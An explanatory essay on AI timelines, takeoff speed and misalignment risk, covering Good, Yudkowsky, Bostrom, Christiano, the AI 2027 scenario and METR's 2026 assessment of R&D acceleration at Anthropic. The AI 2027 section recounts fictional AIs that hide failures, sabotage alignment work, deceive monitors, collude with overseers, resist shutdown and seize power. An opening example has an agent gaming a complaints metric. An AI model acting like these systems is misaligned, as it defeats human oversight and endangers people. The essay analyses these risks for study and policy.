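# Short AI Timelines, Misalignment Risk, and How Leaders Should Weigh Unlikely Catastrophes

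## What timelines, takeoff and misalignment risk are

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In ordinary products, this usually causes a nuisance or a local accident. Some researchers expect far worse from a misaligned system more capable than any human expert. These researchers want governments and companies to prioritize the problem over almost everything else, because many forecasts of advanced AI now point to 2027. Others reply that the dates and probabilities are too uncertain to guide policy. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating five separate questions: when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much would be lost by delaying action.

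### Why a misaligned system could be hard to correct

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent does so by marking complaints as resolved without helping the customers. The code has no bugs, but the agent followed a measure that didn't match what the company wanted. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the term "technical failure" for cases where builders misjudge in this way how their own system works. The term appears in his draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008.

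A manager who notices the problem with the complaints agent can fix it by rewriting the instruction, but this might fail with a far more capable agent. Such an agent could predict that a new instruction would leave more complaints open, which is worse by its current goal, so it would have a reason to hide its methods or block the change. Yudkowsky compares this to a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would not knowingly take it, because he judges it by his current preferences. He meant this as good news about well-built systems, which would have no motive to corrupt themselves, but an agent with a bad goal would have the same reason to protect it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasts this with ordinary engineering, where a pile of uranium bricks will not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod that an operator inserts.

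The same reasoning can explain why an AI might seek power. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that greater intelligence does not bring better goals, so an extremely capable system can pursue something worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Even an agent built around a complaints counter would have a use for more computers, more money and fewer people able to interfere. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power against the will of humans.

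These arguments describe what a capable system would have reason to do if it had such a goal, but they don't establish whether a real system will have one. Yudkowsky himself warned against skipping that question. He wrote that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The system imagined in the 2022 paper has a randomly chosen goal, but developers do not choose goals at random. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes at length Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who argued that large language models are easier to align than earlier game-playing systems because they come with detailed knowledge of human preferences and do not start out as agents with aims of their own. This is a fair point about how language models start out, but companies have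 since turned them into agents, and a system can know what people prefer without pursuing it.

An AI takeover would be an existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines these as risks that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely or permanently lose most of the future it could have had. The second half matters for AI because people could survive a takeover and still lose all say over what happens next.

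### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a short timeline predicts this will happen within a few years. Takeoff is the period between AI that roughly matches human experts and AI that far exceeds them. A fast takeoff lasts months, while a slow one lasts years or decades.

Timelines and takeoff are separate forecasts. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports a 2014 survey of experts in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a timeline, and a long one by present standards. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. This second forecast is about takeoff, and someone could keep it unchanged while moving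 the 2040 date ten years earlier.

Crossing the two gives four situations, which would feel very different from inside a government.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | The crisis arrives during the present term of office and is over before parliament can pass a law. | Ministers meet one shock after another with half-built rules, but can learn from each before the next. |
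| **Long timeline** | Decades of calm, in which the warnings come to sound stale, end in a few months that depend on what earlier governments prepared. | Successive governments adapt laws, schools and defences as the machines improve, much as they did during industrialisation. |

In a footnote to its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI preferred a short timeline with a slow takeoff, although a long timeline with a slow takeoff looks more comfortable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI generally smarter than humans.) *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning. It concedes that a long timeline would be better if takeoff were slow either way, but doubts that it would be. At the time, a handful of Western companies led the field, few enough to coordinate. Waiting might also build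 up a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use, making a late takeoff abrupt. And a month during takeoff may be more useful than a month before it, since researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and legislators can regulate something they have seen.

One reader of that essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. I think this objection is hard to answer, because a company that hurries will certainly shorten the timeline but may not slow the takeoff. In its statement, OpenAI also predicted that the final stages of the transition would go quickly even if it began slowly.

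### The intelligence explosion, from Good to Christiano

The idea of a very fast takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, a timeline that the website Boys Who Cried AI now lists among failed predictions. The missed date does not weaken his argument about takeoff, which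 only describes what happens once the machine exists.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter focused on recursive self-improvement. Humans have accumulated knowledge and tools without ever redesigning their own brains, but an AI might rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries. In the same year he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

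Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement is. If every round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the total gain never reaches twice the first, however many rounds follow. Yudkowsky later described the issue using *k*, a number from reactor physics that gives the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came late. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and uses the reactor to classify positions on AI. In a "fizzle", each gain in ability takes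 exponentially more computing, and progress stalls. In a "combustion", AI feeds into the world economy and speeds up growth, but no single system gets far ahead of the others. In an "explosion", a single system immediately uses its gains to get better software and more hardware.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea a compact form. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by how hard it is to improve, its recalcitrance:

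dI/dt = O / R

At first the effort *O* comes from human engineers. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so *O* rises with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I*, intelligence grows exponentially when *R* is constant, faster than exponentially when *R* falls, and linearly when *R* rises in proportion to *I*. The equation is true by definition, so the dispute is only about how *R* and *O* behave. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall around human level, and that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. Critics replied that slow steps, such as physical experiments, would hold the process back however fast the thinking became.

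In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slower takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build slightly worse versions of the decisive AI first, and these will already transform the world. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double.

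Yudkowsky replied that smooth progress on the right measure can still look like a jump. If a system's effective IQ tripled every year, the step from 5 to 15 would attract little attention, but the step from 66 to 200 would change everything. He also pointed to evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, yet only the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies select AI for usefulness at every step and will not miss large, easy gains. I find this a good response to the chimpanzee example, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees, but his answer does not address the argument from self-improvement. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

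A takeoff called "slow" in this debate may still take only a few years. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

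Three years is a short time for a state to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, while human deliberation and institutional schedules speed up far less. They calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, believed that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

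### Probability, stakes and urgency

Probability is how likely an outcome is, and the stakes are how much harm it would do. Urgency is how much people lose by acting later instead of now. A risk can have high probability and high stakes but low urgency. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that humanity will die out at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe. That outcome is certain and the loss would be total, but it doesn't require any action this year.

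Suppose engineers find that the dam above a town will give way in about sixty years and that strengthening it takes five. The danger is grave and close to certain, but the town loses little by waiting a decade to start, and may gain if building methods improve. If the repair took fifty-eight years, the same dam would be an emergency now. The two cases differ only in lead time, the time a safeguard needs to become effective once work on it starts.

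An AI timeline creates urgency when it is shorter than the time needed to put safeguards in place, so even a long timeline can be urgent. Takeoff speed determines whether anyone can safely wait for clearer evidence. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that if little time separates the first serious warning incidents from highly capable systems, researchers and policymakers have less chance to learn from the warning.

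Speed may also make a catastrophe more likely. AI Impacts compares the problem to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. The same page lists the reply that AI may also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. Delay has risks too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that each year of delay would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, as safety research advances, and add about a one-in-a-million chance of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid strike. On those figures, delay is much safer. The comparison is much closer once engineered pathogens and other new technologies are included, because a well-aligned superintelligence might protect against them.

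Speed may also change how valuable it is to act now. It could make acting now more valuable even if it left the probability of disaster unchanged, as with the dam. It could make acting now less valuable if too little time remained to get any safeguard ready.

The last question is how a decision-maker should weigh an uncertain catastrophe against harms that are certain. Fraud, cyberattacks, discrimination and unsafe chatbot advice have victims today, and a minister can count them. An AI takeover has had none so far, and informed people's estimates of its probability differ by large factors, with some people not considering it small. Money and attention given to one problem are often unavailable for the other.

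## The AI 2027 scenario: why speed might raise the risk

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a short timeline and a fast takeoff could end in an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offered the story as a prediction, not a recommendation. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since put the full automation of coding another three to five years later. The order of events matters more here than the dates because it forms an argument about what happens when AI improves faster than the people in charge can react.

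### From automated coding to automated research

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. OpenBrain trains its AI systems mainly to do AI research, so that they can help it build better systems sooner. The scenario calls the resulting speedup the AI R&D acceleration. At an acceleration of 1.5, the company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers only progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace, so an acceleration of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

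| Date in the scenario | Leading system | AI R&D acceleration | Situation at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | The AI codes well under close management. |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AIs. |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AIs do all the coding. |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human researchers have nothing useful to add. |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | AIs dominate the research, and the White House sees an arms race. |
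| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | A single copy does AI research better than any human. |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed, yet the acceleration only rises from 3 to 4. Coding is just one part of research, and someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. The larger gains come over the summer, as the AIs acquire the judgment to choose and interpret experiments, which researchers call "research taste". Even in September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at fifty times human speed only produce an acceleration of 50, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run enough experiments.

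Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the arithmetic behind these dates in *Takeoff Forecast*. They first estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI help or extra computing power for training. Their median estimates were four years from automated coding to an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, 19 more years to one vastly better than any human researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence in every field. They then divided these times by the acceleration, which they put at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 at the four milestones. At a constant acceleration of 25, the 19-year step would take about nine months, and at 250 it would take four weeks. Because the acceleration rises from 25 to 250 during that step, the median dates for its start and end are about four months apart. All three steps, which add up to more than a century of human research, take roughly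 one year.

The forecast is very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95-year step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the one for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Intervals this wide support the claim that a one-year takeoff is possible, but they give little reason to expect one.

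According to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sceptics expect two bottlenecks to slow the process: the supply of computing power, and the time that factories and regulators need before AI can change the economy. The reply to the first is that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips, as researchers have done for years. Slow adoption weakens the scenario less than one might expect, because its decisive events in 2027 take place inside one company.

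Lifland explained a newer version of the model in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. In this version, a tenfold gain in software efficiency gives the AIs better research taste, which multiplies research effort by 10^*M*. But good ideas get harder to find, so the next tenfold gain requires the total stock of past research to grow by a factor of 10^*β*. If *M* is greater than *β*, each tenfold gain comes sooner than the one before, and an intelligence explosion follows. If *M* is smaller, each gain takes longer. Comparing *M* with *β* serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's *k*, but researchers can try to measure *M* and *β*. Lifland's team estimates *M* partly by asking how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones, and *β* from the history of the field. His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is now two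 years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten.

### The warning signs and the vote

Agent-3 flatters its users, hides failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. OpenBrain trains it to be honest and these incidents become rarer, which could mean that Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. The training can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer, and elsewhere it rewards answers that look honest. Agent-4 gets far more training, mostly to succeed at long, difficult tasks. It develops goals of continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding a shutdown. It also understands that these differ from the goals OpenBrain wants it to have, and hides this.

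In September 2027, Agent-3 discovers that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its workings. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was putting some of its effort into sabotage. Probes that scan its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes often raise false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind, running a copy of Agent-2 that Chinese spies stole in February. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo from the safety team to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide what to do.

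In the first ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 becomes more careful. Its main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, the systems that monitor Agent-5 are obsolete or colluding with it. China's leader, frightened by the argument that the AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. Agent-5 then gains power by ordinary means, advising and lobbying with great skill. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans could have kept control, though nobody notices at the time. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

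The second ending of *AI 2027* starts with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside experts. They ask isolated copies the same questions, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English, so people can read its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned and much less capable, with an acceleration of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The President responds by shutting down the AI projects of five American rivals and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Safer-2, ready by January 2028, is aligned, and by April Safer-4 is superintelligent. The safety team knows that it has "just one shot to get this right", and some members beg for more time. They don't get it, but the team is lucky and the outcome is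 good.

The team did not originally want the slowdown ending to depend on luck. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for a while to find a slowdown that would still end well if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. None of their versions seemed realistic, because a longer pause would have required far more cooperation between the US and China than they could imagine. The group has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

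The scenario is useful as a chain of causes, each concrete enough for a reader to check, but it is not evidence that real systems will be misaligned. Lifland said that the team had a quantitative model of takeoff but not of alignment, and that misalignment was the team's median view when it started. He recalled that they gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AIs acquiring the specific kind of goals they have in the story.

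### Six ways in which speed could do harm

Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it, and the same training spread over ten years might have produced the same goals. Speed takes away the opportunity to notice the problem and correct it.

Most obviously, safety researchers run out of time. OpenBrain has only six months between automated coding and Agent-4. That would do no harm if AI accelerated safety research as much as everything else, because those six months would then contain several years' worth of safety research. The worry depends on safety research falling behind. There is good reason to expect that, because an AI can easily score thousands of ideas for a faster algorithm, but nobody knows how to score whether an AI has really adopted a goal. In the story, Agent-4 also holds back the small part of alignment research that might expose it. In the slowdown ending, by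 contrast, AIs with readable thoughts help OpenBrain do within a few months what would have taken hundreds of top researchers many years to do alone.

A fast takeoff also leaves fewer accidents to learn from, which was Carlsmith's concern. OpenBrain gets its clearest warning when Agent-4 is already running much of the company, and it has only weeks to interpret that warning. More years with weaker systems would have helped only if weak systems fail for the same reasons as strong ones and companies fix those causes. OpenBrain usually patches the behavior it has noticed without knowing whether the cause is still there. A system that hides its goals well may also cause no accidents, however slow the takeoff. In the race ending, the people who warned of a takeover look foolish during the quiet years before it happens.

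Once AIs do research that humans can't follow, humans must rely on them to align the next generation, and a single misaligned generation can pass its goals on to all the later ones. To do that, a misaligned AI has to succeed at alignment where its makers failed. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland why Agent-4 should find alignment easy if it is so hard for us. Lifland answered that Agent-4 would put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as humans could. He added, less confidently, that it may be easier to reproduce goals that training has already produced once than to instill different ones. The first answer is strong if Agent-4 is as capable as the scenario describes. But if Filan's objection is right, a misaligned AI would have reason to fear its own successors and slow progress down, and Agent-4 does hold back some research to gain time.

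Human oversight weakens even before that. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain leaves much of the checking to Agent-2, and later has Agent-3 check Agent-4. Each supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises. This would be less of a problem if checking were much easier than doing the work, or if people could read the AI's reasoning. The AI models of 2025 wrote their reasoning in words. In March 2027, OpenBrain switches to a method in which the AI passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which humans can't read and which may carry over a thousand times more information. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep the reasoning readable, and companies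 in a race are tempted not to, since readable systems may be slower.

Institutions can fall behind when AI progress accelerates. In the story, Britain's AI safety institute has still not seen the new models in May 2027, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only publicly released models. Britain and other close allies get limited access to Agent-3 in August. Congress issues subpoenas in October, when OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Such delays are fatal only if institutions can't act faster and have prepared nothing in advance. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, the President takes control of the rival companies' computing power within weeks of the vote, because the Defense Production Act provides the authority and officials had already done most of the time-consuming work by drawing up the plan in August.

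Finally, speed intensifies the race by making a small lead more valuable. If algorithmic progress is 50 times faster than the human pace, two months bring as much of it as eight years would have, and a company that pauses for two months could forgo all of that progress. The race becomes dangerous when rivals are close, when each fears the other's victory more than its own AI, and when neither can verify that the other has stopped. In the race ending, though, the United States is ahead when it rejects China's request for a pause, so ambition does as much damage as fear. Lifland told AXRP that he now finds it more likely that several American companies will stay close to one another in capability. This could make the race worse, but it could also narrow the gap between what companies have internally and what the public can see, spread power more widely, and provide rival AIs to watch for a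 rogue one.

Most of these mechanisms depend on how fast takeoff is, not on when it starts. A one-year takeoff beginning in 2045 would overwhelm human supervisors just as badly as one beginning in 2027. An early start is harmful mainly because it leaves fewer years for safety research and legislation. It might therefore be better overall if it also made takeoff slower.

### Why an earlier arrival could be safer

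OpenAI argued for a short timeline because waiting builds up spare computing power, which could make a later takeoff more abrupt. *AI 2027* lends this some support, because a shortage of computing power for experiments holds OpenBrain back throughout 2027. With ten times as many chips, the same Agent-4 could have tested more ideas and improved faster. But an early start only helps if it makes takeoff slow enough to manage. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year without any increase in training compute. If better software alone can drive takeoff at that pace, an early start still leaves very little time.

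Early arrival may also mean fewer actors. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese points out that as hardware gets cheaper, more organizations can afford to build a superintelligence, including small ones without safety teams. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one. A few large laboratories are also easier to inspect. But hurrying those laboratories would leave less time for alignment research, so McAleese suggests that it might be better to slow hardware progress, which would keep the number of actors small without giving up that time. Having few actors may not provide much safety, though, since two are enough for a ruinous race in *AI 2027*.

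A third argument is that delay prolongs our exposure to other dangers. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as nuclear war, which add up for as long as the world is vulnerable to them, and step risks, which come with a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence might end the state risks, so each year without one adds risk. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, starting from a 50% chance of catastrophe for a superintelligence built in 2022. He estimates that all the state risks together add 0.003 points a year, about 300 times less.

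The comparison with other new technologies is harder. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other such human-made dangers at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, people might face one dangerous step instead of several. But 8% spread evenly over a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the risk that a year of alignment research removes on McAleese's figures. Hurrying makes sense if the other dangers are concentrated in the next few decades, or if a year of research achieves much less than he assumes. If it removed only 0.05 points of risk, for instance, delay would do more harm than good. McAleese calls his estimate very uncertain, so this possibility is hard to dismiss.

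### What takeoff speed means for safety research

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect* (2022) that takeoff speed also determines which research is worth doing. If takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does today, so the people who already worry about existential risk will have to do most of the alignment research themselves and should try to solve the technical problem. If takeoff is slow, companies will run into alignment problems in ordinary products and pay many engineers to work on them. The people worried about existential risk should then predict which parts of the problem these engineers will neglect, and work on those.

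Shlegeris gave the example of using AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. He had thought only alignment researchers would come up with this idea, but later concluded that companies would obviously try a simple version of it. On this view, the researchers' real contribution was working out the limits of such methods, and some safety work is much less valuable than it looks because somebody else would have done it a few years later.

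*AI 2027* fits neither of his two cases neatly. Takeoff is fast, but OpenBrain does a good deal of standard alignment work. It stages debates between copies of its AI, sets traps to tempt them into misbehaving, and scans their internal activity. Until the vote, however, it is unwilling to give up speed when the results are worrying. If that is realistic, some of the most useful work before a fast takeoff would be to agree on what evidence should make a company stop.

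How fast a researcher expects AI to advance also affects which futures seem worth preparing for. Lifland said slower takeoffs feel less pressing to him because people can do something about them later. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* questions whether this reasoning should lead everyone to focus on short timelines, since some strategies that pay off in long ones have to start now. The essay adds that preventing a takeover is worth more in futures that would otherwise go well, and these may not be the ones in which AI arrives soonest.

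### How much the arrival date changes the forecasts

In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely AI would be to cause an existential catastrophe, depending on when AGI arrived. As far as he knew, no earlier survey had asked this. He also gave his own answers, two and a half years before *AI 2027* came out.

| Arrival of AGI | Lifland's probability of this date | Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives then |
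|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Delaying AGI from the late 2020s until after 2060 would lower the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 45%, or by at most half a percentage point for each year of delay. That is a small reduction for more than thirty years of waiting, although anyone who believed the figures would still consider a 15-point cut in existential risk very valuable.

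Lifland explained why he found the date only moderately important. He thought that things would go well about half the time. In 10% of all cases, alignment would turn out to be fairly easy, and extra years would hardly matter. In another 20%, hard technical work would solve it, and he expected extra time to help most in these cases. In the remaining 20% that went well, governments and companies would also help by slowing AI development. A later date might bring more warning incidents in these cases, but it might also put less cautious people in the lead, so he was unsure whether waiting would help.

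Other participants saw a stronger effect. Kokotajlo put the risk at 90% for arrival between 2025 and 2030 and at 50% for arrival after 2060. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave 12% and 4% for the same periods, a fall of two thirds but only eight percentage points. The participants were volunteers from a community that already worried about AI, so their average means little, and their disagreement is more revealing. Their answers for arrival between 2025 and 2030 ranged from 3% to 99%, a wider gap than that between any one person's forecasts for different dates.

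The thread's question was also only about the date, not the speed of takeoff. Someone who expects takeoff to last a year whenever it begins could accept every mechanism in *AI 2027* and still give nearly the same risk for 2028 as for 2060.

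## METR's study of Anthropic and the forecasts it moved

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, they had to guess how much AI would speed up AI research. In the autumn of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, went into Anthropic, the leading AI company that develops the Claude models, to measure the speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates forward and named METR's study as the biggest reason.

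### What METR was allowed to examine

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

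METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. This is a loss because much of the danger in *AI 2027* comes from safety research falling behind, and METR's study can't show whether this is happening.

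The records did include the date on which each model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally see only launch dates, and some models never launch. By the time a company launches a model, it may already have been using that model to help build its successor.

### The estimate of a doubled pace

METR's main measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

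The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The size of the speedup also depends a lot on when the faster period is assumed to begin. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of figures that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, finds that if the trend breaks at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second figure depends heavily on one jump of about eight points in two months,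 between Opus 4.6 and a model called Mythos Preview.

After that jump, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap and would then return to its old pace. The unreleased models make this less plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single leap, but the internal ones continue along the steeper line. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

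The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the combined figure could be the misleading one. Outsiders have no good way to tell which explanation is right, which matters because 1.4 would be a much less dramatic finding.

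Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar limit in public data. Three of its four measures show an acceleration, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train on it directly.

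METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, AI is mostly making human researchers faster, since METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life".

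### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table listing what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

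These gaps affect some conclusions much more than others. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend and argue about its slope, but they can't examine METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. A forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on both conclusions, because there is no feedback loop if hiring caused the acceleration, and the loop will soon stop if a bottleneck is close.

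One reason to trust METR's judgment is that it disclosed the redactions and its own conflicts of interest. Another is that, as Mowshowitz notes, its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not confirming what they already believed. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Even full access might not resolve the question, since METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

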